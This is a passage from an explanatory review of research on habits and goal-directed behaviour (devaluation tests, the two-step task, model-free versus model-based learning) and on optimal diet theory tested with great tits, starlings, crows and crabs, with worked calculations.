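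| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Eating one snack to satiety |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Eating one snack to satiety |

People adjusted well in all five experiments. In the shock task, for example, responses fell by 74 per cent for the unplugged wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. Longer training did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any of the five.

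Some of the five failures are more informative than others. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did. The shock experiment barely favoured either hypothesis, and people with only two trials per cue may not have fully learned the task. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with half as much.

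Small differences in procedure may explain the conflict with Tricomi's result. De Wit and colleagues reminded their participants every day that they could stop pressing if they no longer wanted a snack. Tricomi gave that instruction only on the first day, so her one-day group had just heard it and her three-day group had heard it two days earlier. The 2009 effect could therefore have come from participants forgetting the instruction rather than from a stronger habit. The noise and stress of the scanner might also have weakened their goal-directed control. Training may have been too short in all these experiments, since a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254.

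Group averages can also hide individual habits. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Pool and colleagues in which about two thirds of participants pressed equally for the spoiled and unspoiled food, while the rest strongly preferred the unspoiled food. The group as a whole pressed significantly more for the unspoiled food, so a conventional analysis would have classified everyone as goal-directed.

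More recently, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported inducing habits with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed despite having more practice and more rewards, which repetition alone can't explain. The companion test, contingency degradation, has not detected habits in people so far (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

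### A habit defined by what is missing

Researchers usually call the pressing habitual if the rat presses just as much after the food has lost its value, so they infer a habit from the absence of an effect. Critics object that a subject can fail to adjust for many other reasons. It may be confused, it may not have learned which action produces which outcome, or it may be trying things out once the food stops coming. A small experiment can also miss a real difference by chance.

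*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to the insular cortex, a brain region involved in taste, learned to press levers and pull chains normally. Reducing the food's value had less effect on them than on other rats, but only when the experimenters withheld the food during the test. This suggests that they had trouble remembering what the absent food was worth. Their pressing would look habitual by the usual criterion, but the damage may have impaired a memory that goal-directed behaviour needs.

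*The evaluation of devaluation* points out that people who are full may keep pressing to collect snacks for later. Its experimenters replaced food with money and made one outcome a loss, so that nobody would have a reason to stockpile it. People also lean towards the key that earns popcorn when they see a picture linked to popcorn, even if they have just eaten their fill of it and have had very little training. The picture seems to bring popcorn to mind rather than trigger a key press directly.

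The ambiguity matters for psychiatry. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept pressing a pedal to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them. They might have unusually strong habits or unusually weak goal-directed control, and the devaluation test cannot distinguish the two. De Wit and colleagues note that in a related task, patients' errors correlated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome, but not with their knowledge of which response went with which cue. This favours weak goal-directed control as the explanation.

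Researchers also disagree about whether model-free learning is a habit at all. It uses stored values, so it depends on past reward, whereas Kevin Miller and colleagues proposed that habits come from repetition alone, regardless of reward. Several studies have compared devaluation with a sequential task that measures planning without a separate revaluation phase. In three such comparisons that de Wit and colleagues cite, people who planned more adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to adjustment. In the phone game, planning was unrelated to adjustment, and model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. These results conflict, but none supports treating "model-free" and "habitual" as synonyms.

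A single action can also combine both kinds of control. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine suggest that people choose a whole sequence of steps for its outcome and then run through it without checking each one. Someone who sets off for the dry cleaner's may follow the familiar routine and drive to work instead. An experimenter could therefore find the same behavior habitual or goal-directed, depending on whether they tested a single step or the decision to set off.

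Better evidence for a habit would be a result that a habit would produce but a lapse in attention or memory would not. If the surroundings trigger the response, it should weaken when the surroundings change, even though the person and the outcome stay the same. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit no longer predicted how much stale popcorn they ate.

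## The two-step task and whether people plan

A devaluation experiment changes an outcome's value once and then tests the subject. The two-step task changes outcome values slightly on every trial, about 200 times per session. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* to measure planning and model-free learning in the same people at the same time.

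Each trial begins with a choice between two options marked with Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A leads to coloured screen X 70 per cent of the time and to coloured screen Y the other 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. Researchers call the usual route a common transition and the other a rare one. On the second screen, the person chooses between two more options, and the chosen one pays either a coin or nothing. Each of the four second-screen options has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so people have to keep learning. Participants knew that these chances would drift and that the transition probabilities would stay fixed. They also knew that each first option led mainly to one screen, but they had to find out which.

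### One trial and two responses to it

Suppose both screens start with a value of 0.5, and treat each screen as having a single value instead of one for each of its options. A person chooses A, lands on Y by a rare transition, and wins a coin. The win raises Y's value from 0.5 to 0.8, while X stays at 0.5. A planner works out what each first choice is now worth from where it leads:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59
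- B: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

The planner switches to B, which is the usual way to reach Y. A model-free learner stores one value for A and one for B, and ignores the route. Choosing A ended in a coin, so the stored value of A rises to 0.8, B stays at 0.5, and the learner chooses A again. The table gives the values for the four possible outcomes of choosing A, assuming a missing coin lowers a value from 0.5 to 0.2.

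| Transition and outcome | Planner's values | Planner's next choice | Model-free values | Model-free learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, coin | A 0.71, B 0.59 | A | A 0.8, B 0.5 | A |
| Common, no coin | A 0.29, B 0.41 | B | A 0.2, B 0.5 | B |
| Rare, coin | A 0.59, B 0.71 | B | A 0.8, B 0.5 | A |
| Rare, no coin | A 0.41, B 0.29 | A | A 0.2, B 0.5 | B |

The two methods disagree only after rare transitions. Researchers therefore plot how often people repeat their first choice after each of the four kinds of trial, a measure called the stay probability. A model-free learner stays more often after a coin, whatever the transition. A planner stays more often after a coin if the transition was common, and less often if it was rare. Statisticians call this an interaction between reward and transition.

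Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both patterns. Winning a coin made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare transition. The effect of reward was positive in 14 people and smaller after rare transitions in 10, including seven who showed both effects. They then fitted a model in which each person's choices depend on a weighted average of the planner's values and the model-free ones. The median weight on the planner's values was 39 per cent. People also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened.

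The brain scans did not separate the two methods either. Many researchers had linked the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to model-free learning, because its activity follows the difference between expected and received reward. Daw and colleagues found that this activity also reflected expectations based on planning, more so in people whose choices showed more planning. They suggest that the brain may use planning to train the stored values, letting a person later act on a plan without working it out again.

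A subject can show the planner's pattern without looking ahead at the moment of choice. The transitions never change in this task, so a subject with only the successor representation's stored forecast would also show the pattern, much as it would pass a devaluation test.

### Learners that look like planners

Daw's design was hard to use with animals because clever choices earned little extra reward, so several groups set out to build simpler versions with larger differences between good and bad options. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a version with one option on each second screen and common transitions on 80 per cent of trials. One second screen gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and they swapped every 50 trials. In this version, a model-free learner, which ignored the transitions by design, showed a clear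 interaction between reward and transition.

This happens because of the learner's preferences before the trial. Suppose X currently pays 80 per cent of the time, which makes A the better first choice. The learner gets a coin after a common transition with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, if it chose A, and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, if it chose B. It gets a coin after a rare transition with probability 0.04 if it chose A and 0.16 if it chose B. Most coins after common transitions therefore follow good choices, while most coins after rare transitions follow bad ones. A model-free learner is more likely to choose well when its stored values already differ a lot, and in that case it will probably repeat the choice whatever happens. Trials on which the learner seems to take the transition into account are therefore often trials on which it already had a strong preference.

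The correction is to include in the statistical analysis whether each choice was the better one at the time. In the simplified task, this removed the false interaction completely. When the chances of payment drifted instead of swapping, a yes-or-no measure of the better choice left some of the interaction, and Akam and colleagues had to use the size of the difference between the two screens' chances of payment. Good choices and the interaction are also correlated in a real planner, so the correction removes some of the real interaction too. It reduced the interaction of a simulated planner by about a third, so experimenters may need more data to get a reliable answer. In Daw's original version, the false interaction was so small that Akam and colleagues did not think it affected the published results on people.

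Other fairly small changes to the design can cause similar trouble. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) used two examples to show that such changes can alter the pattern each kind of learner produces, so that purely model-free learners can show an interaction.

The correction cannot help when a subject has learned a better rule. Because each screen stays good for a while, the place where a coin last appeared is a cue to the best first choice. A subject could learn to choose A after a coin on X or a miss on Y, and B after a coin on Y or a miss on X. These four responses exactly match the planner's choices in the table, but they require no forecast of where A and B lead, and with enough practice they could become a habit. Akam and colleagues' simulations show that this rule can be detected because it depends only on the last trial, while the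 planner's choices also depend on earlier trials, whose influence fades gradually.

A more refined version of the rule passes that test too. After every coin or miss, the subject updates its estimate of which screen is currently the good one, and it has one fixed response for each of the two cases. In the simplified task, this subject earned as much as the planner, and its choices looked almost the same. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. People usually do about 200 trials, and a real subject is unlikely to match either model exactly.

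People in the original experiment probably did not use such rules, since they had been told how the task worked and had little time to discover the regularity. The worry is greater for animals, which often practise for a long time before the recordings start. It also applies to recurrent neural networks, which researchers have tested on the same task. One remedy is to swap the transitions from time to time, so that A starts to lead mainly to Y. A planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust, but a fixed rule linking "coin on X" to "choose A" gives the wrong answer half the time. Swapping the transitions also shows when a subject relies on a stored forecast. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment with this design.

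### Planners that look like learners

The opposite mistake is to take a planner who misunderstands the task for a model-free learner. Suppose a planner moves a screen's value 80 per cent of the way towards the outcome after a common transition but only 20 per cent after a rare one, perhaps regarding the rare visit as a fluke. If all values start at 0.5, the values after choosing A are as follows.

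| Transition and outcome | Value of A | Value of B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, coin | 0.78 | 0.62 | +0.16 |
| Common, no coin | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| Rare, coin | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.04 |
| Rare, no coin | 0.47 | 0.43 | +0.04 |

Averaged over the two transitions, A has an advantage of 0.06 after a coin and a disadvantage of 0.06 after a miss. The standard analysis treats this overall effect of reward as a sign of model-free learning, but every value in the table comes from planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated some planners with these two learning rates and others that wrongly believed one of the first symbols was unlucky. The standard analysis classified both kinds as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

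They also gave people better instructions. Instead of abstract symbols and percentages, participants got a story, about magic carpets in one version and spaceships in another, that explained why the rare transitions happened. The probabilities were the same as in Daw's version. The median weight on planning was 0.76 and 0.79 in the two story versions, compared with 0.39 in Daw's data and 0.27 in a repetition of Daw's task with 206 people. The gap is large, but instructions were not the only difference. The story versions had only 45 participants between them, and the 206 came from a different study.

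These are early figures, but the published paper reaches a similar conclusion. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) report that people given detailed instructions mostly planned, with little or no simple model-free influence, and that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways. They write in a post about the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, that they had set out to study habits. They began to suspect a problem with the instructions because participants sometimes responded to reward in a way that neither planning nor model-free learning could explain.

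The spaceship version also allowed a more direct test for model-free learning, because it used different starting pictures with the same meaning. A coin won after one picture should affect a model-free learner's choice only when that picture comes back. The small remaining effect of reward was similar across the pictures, which is expected if people misunderstood the task but not if they relied on values stored for each picture.

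Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the work with the improved instructions. They confirmed that the instructions strengthened planning, but they still found a significant effect of reward, and excluding people who had failed questions about the task made no meaningful difference. The effect was larger when each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so that the same picture always went with the same key. There is no obvious reason why misunderstanding the transitions would make position matter. Feher da Silva and Hare are probably right that poor instructions inflate the model-free share, but these results make it unlikely that poor instructions account for all of it.

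Fixed positions also make another explanation possible, Dezfouli and Balleine's idea that people choose whole sequences of steps. A person who chooses "A, then the left-hand option" as one unit and wins a coin will value the whole unit more highly, and will repeat A even if the transition was rare. This looks model-free to the experimenter, although the person chose the sequence because of the outcome they expected. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments to separate such sequences from model-free learning and concluded that people use both. The explanation is less plausible for Daw's original version, in which the options swapped sides at random, so a fixed run of key presses would have been of little use.

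### Being told and finding out

If the instructions matter this much, people may plan only when someone has explained the task. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) tested people on a version of the task before and after explaining how it worked. At first people mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded, and only a minority began to plan from experience alone. The explanation greatly increased planning.

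Economides and colleagues reported in 2015 that people's choices in the two-step task looked more like planning after extended training, whereas Adams's rats became less sensitive to the food's value with long training. A demanding second task, which normally disrupts planning in this task, also stopped interfering. Some participants may have started with a wrong idea of the task and corrected it with practice. Akam and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training gradually replaces planning with a rule that tracks where the coins are and needs less attention. To decide between the two, an experimenter could swap the transitions without warning after long training and see whether people adjust as quickly as they did when the task was new. People who had come to rely on the rule should do worse than people who had come to understand the task better.

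### Whether planning earns anything

Planning takes effort, so a person who could plan may sensibly decide not to. In Akam and colleagues' simulations of Daw's task, a planner won a coin on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, with both tuned to earn as much as possible. Neither did significantly better than a simulated subject that chose at random on the first screen and learned only on the second. Choosing at random throughout wins 50 per cent of the time. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

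Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, made the same criticism and changed the task so that planning earns more reward. Planning adds little reward in Daw's task because the four chances of payment are often close together and change slowly, and because a single coin reveals little about whether an option pays 60 or 40 per cent of the time. In the version Kool's group has used since, the second stage gives a number of points that drifts between 0 and 9, so a single visit is far more informative. This version also removes the rare transitions, so each first choice always leads to the same place.

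This version has no rare transitions, so it uses two starting screens to tell a planner from a model-free learner. Each screen shows its own pair of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship goes to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and an alien on each planet hands out points. Suppose a person flies from the first screen to the purple planet and gets 9 points, and the next trial starts on the second screen. A planner knows which ship on this screen goes to the purple planet and takes it. A model-free learner has learned only that the ship on the first screen is good, so the 9 points don't help it choose on the second.

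*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test whether people learn for themselves when planning is worth the effort. In the first 125 trials, the starting screen changed between trials 80 per cent of the time for one group and 20 per cent of the time for the other. Planning is more useful when the screen keeps changing, because repeating the last good choice is then often impossible. Nobody told the 140 participants, all psychology students, about this difference. In the next 125 trials, the screen changed half the time for both groups, and the average weight on planning was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 in the other.

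The difference is moderate and comes from the fitted model. When Held and colleagues checked directly whether people returned to the same planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. In their simulations, the weight on planning explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in points earned, even when the screen changed often, so the participants had only a weak signal to learn from. The students knew they should collect as many points as possible, but the points earned them no money.

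People may also get a high weight on planning in this version while doing little looking ahead. A person who receives 9 points on the purple planet could immediately credit both ships that go there, then choose by stored values on the next trial. Held and colleagues suggest using brain imaging to test whether people generalize in this way or think of the planet when they choose.

### Habit and memory in place of stored values

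Anne Collins disputes the usual assumption in the debate over the two-step task that behaviour not produced by planning comes from model-free learning. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), which summarizes a talk on her 2025 paper, working memory and a slow habit process can together produce behaviour that looks like model-free learning. Working memory is fast and takes account of whether a choice was rewarded, but it can hold only a few items. The habit, like those Kevin Miller proposed, grows with repetition alone. Collins reanalysed seven data sets from hundreds of people who had learned by trial and error which response to make, and this combination explained their choices better than models with gradually learned values. In simulations, it also came close to reproducing the behaviour that the value-learning models were supposed to explain.

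Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion by replacing parts of a learning model with neural networks and checking which parts were needed to account for a large set of human choices. The successful models needed flexible memories that kept a rich record of the past, which counts against models that reduce past experience to a single running value for each option.

Collins's data come from simpler tasks than Daw's, so they do not show what people do in the two-step task. But Daw's participants did tend to repeat their first choice whether or not it had been rewarded, as the slow habit would make them do. That habit cannot explain the effect of reward, since it strengthens a choice equally with or without one. Working memory would have to produce that effect, for instance if people remembered that A had just won but forgot how they had reached the reward.

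If people choose by remembering the last coin, overloading their memory should weaken the effect of reward. In 2013, Ross Otto and colleagues gave people a demanding second task and found that their choices looked less like planning and more like simple model-free learning. This could be because people under load rely on a kind of learning that needs little memory, or because they might still remember the last coin but lose track of the transition. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could vary how many trials of other kinds come between two visits to the same choice. The influence of a remembered coin should fade quickly as that number grows, while the influence of a stored value should last.

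## Great tits choosing prey and the all-or-nothing prediction of diet theory

Planning brought no extra reward in Daw's two-step task. Biologists study a foraging problem in which the best policy does bring more reward, and they can calculate exactly when a forager should change its behaviour. A predator that comes across a mediocre item of prey can eat it, or leave it and keep looking for something better.

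### When a poorer item is worth eating

Eating takes time that the forager could have spent searching. The standard diet model, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, takes energy gained per unit of time as its currency. Suppose a bird meets better prey *r*₁ times per second of searching, and each item yields energy *E*₁ and takes *h*₁ seconds to handle. For every second of searching, the bird gains *r*₁*E*₁ and spends another *r*₁*h*₁ seconds handling. If it eats nothing else, its intake rate is

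*r*₁*E*₁/(1 + *r*₁*h*₁)

If it also eats poorer prey, which it meets at a rate *r*₂, the rate becomes

(*r*₁*E*₁ + *r*₂*E*₂)/(1 + *r*₁*h*₁ + *r*₂*h*₂)

The poorer prey add some time during which the bird earns *E*₂/*h*₂, the energy per second of handling that biologists call profitability. Extra time at that rate raises the average only if the rate is above the average already. The bird should therefore eat the poorer prey if

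*E*₂/*h*₂ > *r*₁*E*₁/(1 + *r*₁*h*₁)

If the better prey yields 10 units of energy in 5 seconds and the poorer prey yields 4 units in 4 seconds, the left side is 1. The right side reaches 1 when *r*₁ is 0.2, or one better prey item for every five seconds of searching. The table gives the bird's intake in units of energy per second.

| Better prey met per second | Eats only the better prey | Eats both, meets 0.2 poorer prey per second | Eats both, meets 1 poorer prey per second |
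|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

The bird does better by eating both prey below 0.2 and by ignoring the poorer prey above it. Since *r*₂ does not appear in the condition, the abundance of the poorer prey affects how much better one diet is than the other, but not which is better. A bird that meets a thousand poor items for every good one should still ignore all the poor ones, provided the good ones come often enough.

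The switch should also be all or nothing. Eating half of the poorer prey has the same effect on intake as meeting half as many and eating them all. If eating some of them raises intake, eating all of them raises it more, and if eating some lowers intake, the bird should eat none. Biologists call this the zero-one rule. *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging* (Křivan, 2010) notes that the share eaten makes no difference only at exactly 0.2. With many kinds of prey, the forager should add them in order of profitability until the next one's profitability is below its current intake rate. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021) applies the same algebra to people choosing among media.

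A bird could follow a simpler rule without doing any of this algebra. It could keep a running average of its recent intake and eat an item only if the item's profitability is higher than that average. If the bird currently eats both kinds, its average lies between the poorer prey's profitability and the intake from better prey alone, so the comparison has the same result whichever diet it starts from. In steady conditions the bird would switch at 0.2 without ever comparing the two diets. Even a perfect switch would therefore not show internal optimization, although a failure to switch would count against both the optimizer and this rule.

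### Mealworms on a moving belt

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) offered five captive great tits profitable and unprofitable mealworm prey on a moving belt. The belt let the experimenters set how often a bird met each kind, and the bird couldn't use up the supply by eating.

When both kinds of prey came rarely, the birds took whatever came. When the profitable kind came more often, they ignored the unprofitable kind, however often it passed. This rules out the simple alternative that the birds ate whatever was common, because they would then have taken more of the unprofitable prey when the belt carried more of it.

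The birds did not switch in a single step, however. Between taking everything and taking only the good items, they took some of the poor ones. Biologists call this a partial preference.

In some later tests the birds came no closer to the zero-one rule. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) put the two kinds of prey on the belt in random order, so that a bird could not predict the next item, and used four encounter rates. In 95 per cent of cases the birds ate the better prey when they met it. When good items came less often than the critical rate, in 77 per cent of cases the birds' consumption of poor items did not differ statistically from always attacking. When good items came more often than the critical rate, it did differ in 67 per cent of cases. Differing from always attacking is a lenient test, because the model predicts that the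 birds should stop attacking poor items altogether, and none of them ever did.

A rule that ignores energy could produce both the indifference to the number of poor items and the gradual change. Suppose a bird eats a poor item only if no good one has passed for five seconds. If good items arrive at random, the chance of such a gap is *e* raised to the power −5*r*₁. The bird would take about 61 per cent of poor items when *r*₁ is 0.1, 37 per cent when it is 0.2 and 14 per cent when it is 0.4, no matter how many poor items there were. An experimenter could detect this rule by checking how long after the last good item each choice came. A forager that knew the rates would ignore the gap, because when items arrive at random, a long wait does not change how soon the next good one is likely to come.

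### Why the switch is gradual

Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds sample prey to learn how common and how profitable each kind is. A bird that stopped eating poor items entirely could not notice if they became easier to handle. If this is why the birds keep eating some poor items, the share of those items in their diet should shrink when conditions stay constant for a long time, and rise again after a change.

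Birds might also estimate the encounter rates badly. For example, a bird might count the good items it met in its last 20 seconds of searching and eat poor items if it counted four or fewer. If the true rate is 0.25 per second, the bird should ignore poor items, but random variation would bring its count down to four or fewer about 44 per cent of the time. With a memory of 60 seconds and an equivalent threshold of 12 items, it would make this mistake about 27 per cent of the time. In *A mechanistic model for partial preferences*, Berec and Krivan (2000) simulated predators that knew only the number of prey near them, and local variation again turned the abrupt switch into a gradual decline. If this explanation is right, a bird should take more poor items after a chance shortage of good ones. Spacing the good items evenly along the belt should make the switch much sharper, but it should not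 make the birds sample less.

A bird that confuses the two kinds of prey will take some poor items by mistake. In *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, Getty and Krebs modelled attacks on camouflaged prey using signal detection theory, which describes how to respond to ambiguous evidence. Their model predicts that the probability of attack should vary smoothly with the relative frequency of the two kinds, and not depend on the better kind alone. Great tits adjusted their attacks in the predicted direction but lagged behind the changes in frequency. Their behaviour best suited the average conditions over several hours, reaching back into the day before, which suggests that their choices reflect slow estimates of the mixture as well as confusion.

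A bird may need time to tell good prey from poor. *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit* (Houston, Krebs and Erichsen, 1980) added this time to the diet model and tested it with large and small pieces of mealworm inside a covering. Suppose inspection takes a fifth of a second per item and *r*₁ is 0.3. If the bird meets one poor item per second, inspecting everything and eating only the good items earns 1.09 units per second, compared with 1.08 for eating everything uninspected. If it meets a poor item only once in 20 seconds, inspection earns 1.17 and eating everything earns 1.19. With inspection time included, the best diet therefore depends on how common poor prey are. Since the number of poor items made no difference in the 1977 experiment, inspection time probably mattered little there.

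Differences between birds could make the average switch look gradual even if each bird switches abruptly. If three birds take 3.5, 4 and 5 seconds to handle the same poor item, they should drop it when *r*₁ reaches about 0.27, 0.20 and 0.13. Their average acceptance of the item would then fall in three steps, and with more birds it would look like a smooth slope. The great tits that Berec and colleagues tested never excluded the poor prey completely, so differences between birds cannot fully explain their behaviour.

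In 1987 the theoretical biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed that animals make errors less often when the errors do more harm. A bird that eats a poor item gives up what it would otherwise have gained in those four seconds. When *r*₁ is 0.4, it gives up 5.33 units to gain 4, a loss of 1.33. When *r*₁ is 0.21, the loss is only 0.1. Errors should therefore be frequent near the threshold and rare far from it, which gives a gradual switch.

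Bad estimates would produce the same slope, since a bird near the threshold is more likely to misjudge which side it is on. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could double the energy in both kinds of prey, for instance with richer food that takes just as long to eat. The threshold would stay at 0.2, but each error would lose the bird twice as much energy. The switch should become sharper if birds respond to how much energy their errors lose, and stay the same if they only misjudge the rates. The richer food would fill the birds up sooner, so the sessions would have to be short.

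Křivan shows that partial preferences can also be optimal when many foragers compete. As they eat the better prey, it becomes scarcer, and the population settles where both diets yield energy at the same rate. This may matter in the wild, but it cannot explain the behaviour of a single bird beside a belt that keeps supplying food.

These explanations can all be true at once, and a bird probably samples, misjudges and confuses prey to some extent. A gradual switch is therefore poor evidence against optimization. But the hypothesis that birds optimize also becomes harder to refute, because sampling and errors could explain almost any curve unless the experimenter estimates their size separately.

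### Choosing whichever response comes first

The diet model assumes that the forager meets one item at a time. When two items come into view together, the more profitable one is not always the better choice. Suppose a bird that earns 1 unit per second on average sees one item that yields 3 units in 1 second and another that yields 10 units in 5 seconds. The small item is more profitable, but it yields only 2 units more than the bird would earn on average in the same time, while the large item yields 5 more. *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior* works out how the zero-one rule must change for such encounters.

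Animals may have no special mechanism for choosing between options they meet at the same time. Shapiro, Siller and Kacelnik (2008), in *Simultaneous and sequential choice as a function of reward delay and magnitude*, proposed the Sequential Choice Model, which assumes that simultaneous encounters are rare in nature. In this model, an animal learns how readily to accept each option when it meets that option alone, and the readier it is, the faster it responds. When two options appear together, each prompts its own response, and the animal takes whichever one it responds to first, without comparing them. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Darwin's "tug-of-war" vs. starlings' "horse-racing"*, contrast this process with the way Charles Darwin decided whether to marry, by listing the arguments in two columns and weighing them against each other.

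Suppose a starling responds to option A alone after 1, 2 or 4 seconds, and to option B alone after 3, 5 or 7 seconds, with each time equally likely. A comes first in eight of the nine combinations; the exception is when A takes 4 seconds and B takes 3. The model therefore uses only trials in which the bird had no choice to predict how often it will choose each option.

It also predicts how long choices take. The bird takes 5 seconds on average to respond to B when it meets B alone, but 3 seconds when it chooses B over A, because A wins whenever B is slower. A's average falls from 2.33 to about 2.13 seconds. If the bird instead weighed the options against each other, it should take longer to choose between two options than to respond to one.

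Response times are needed because preferences alone did not show whether the birds compare options. In Shapiro and colleagues' data, the race predicted choices about as well as a formula in which the bird does compare them, choosing each option in proportion to its amount of food divided by its total delay.

In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) tested both predictions. Eight starlings learned to peck symbols that delivered food after a delay. In some sessions they met, one at a time, a symbol with a 5-second delay (A) or one with a 10-second delay (B). In others they met a different 10-second symbol (C) or a 20-second one (D). B and C had the same delay, but B was the worse option in its setting and C was the better option in its own. The experimenters then occasionally offered C together with A or B. They excluded one bird that kept choosing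 the same side.

| Choice | C chosen, predicted from single trials | C chosen, observed |
|---|---|---|
| C (10 s) or A (5 s) | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| C (10 s) or B (10 s) | 70.3% | 69.7% |

The prediction for C against B is very close. A forager that judged the options by their delays would have had no preference, and the birds knew the delays. On test trials without food, their pecking peaked near the right time for each symbol and showed no systematic difference between B and C. They had learned to respond faster to the symbol that was better than its usual alternative.

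For A against C, the birds' preference was much stronger than the race model predicted. Their median response times were 0.57 seconds to A and 0.65 seconds to C. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the birds were already responding about as fast as they could, which hid the difference in value. They accept that something other than the race must then have driven the choice. This is a sizeable concession, because whatever it was could also have operated in the other choice.

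Choices took no longer than single responses for any option. In the simulations, only responses to B became noticeably faster. The birds' responses to B did speed up, but not significantly (*p* = 0.075). With seven birds, a comparison that took a few hundredths of a second would probably have gone unnoticed, so this is good evidence against slow deliberation but weaker evidence for the race.

In *Choice in multi-alternative environments*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and colleagues tested the model in a richer setting. They trained starlings with four delays and then tested all six pairs. Here too, the model's predicted strengths of preference roughly matched the birds' choices.

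The race can also produce partial preferences on the belt. Freidin, Aw and Kacelnik (2009), in *Sequential and simultaneous choices*, gave starlings a rejection option that skipped to the next trial without food. They measured how quickly the birds responded to this option alone, then paired it with each of the food options. If accepting and rejecting race each other and their response times overlap, a bird should sometimes accept a poor item and sometimes reject it, even if it knows the rates exactly and never confuses one item with another.

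Further support comes from an experiment in which extra information made some of starlings' choices worse. When a bird meets an item alone, whether it should accept depends on what else is available, because that determines what the bird gives up by stopping to eat. When it sees two items together, it can often ignore the setting and take the better one. In *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, Freidin and Kacelnik added cues that identified the setting. The birds' accept-or-reject decisions improved, but their choices between two items got worse. An optimizer could have ignored the cues when they were no use. The result is consistent with birds applying what they learned from single encounters to every choice.

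### Crows, crabs and prey that run away

Many other animals behave roughly as the diet model predicts. Lecture notes from UC Santa Cruz describe crows that dig up clams and leave many of the small ones unopened. Howard Richardson and Nicolaas Verbeek calculated when opening a small clam would yield less energy than searching for a larger one, and the share of each size that the crows ate closely matched their prediction. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic test by Robert Elner and Roger Hughes, in which shore crabs with unlimited mussels chose sizes close to the most profitable. As the preferred sizes ran out, the crabs took progressively less profitable mussels, both larger and smaller.

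*Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* reports that most of the tests David Stephens and John Krebs surveyed in 1986 gave the theory at least qualitative support. That support usually meant that animals became choosier when good food was common. An optimizer, a bird that keeps a running average and a bird that waits five seconds would all do that. The predictions of an exact threshold and a single-step switch are harder to meet, and biologists disagree about whether a result that is close but not exact should count against the model.

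Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen concluded in a 2001 review that the model predicts diets less accurately when prey move. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence and increases predation* reports one of their two explanations, that researchers often measure handling time from the moment of capture and leave out the chase. In the worked example, if the better prey took 10 seconds to chase, it would yield 10 units in 15 seconds, or 0.67 per second. The "poorer" prey would then be more profitable, and a forager that preferred it would be following the model even though it appeared to violate it.

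The other explanation is that a predator's diet may depend more on which prey it can catch than on which it chooses. A predator that attacks everything but catches mostly slow animals will seem selective from its diet alone. To tell whether it is choosing, an observer needs to record all its attacks, including those that fail.

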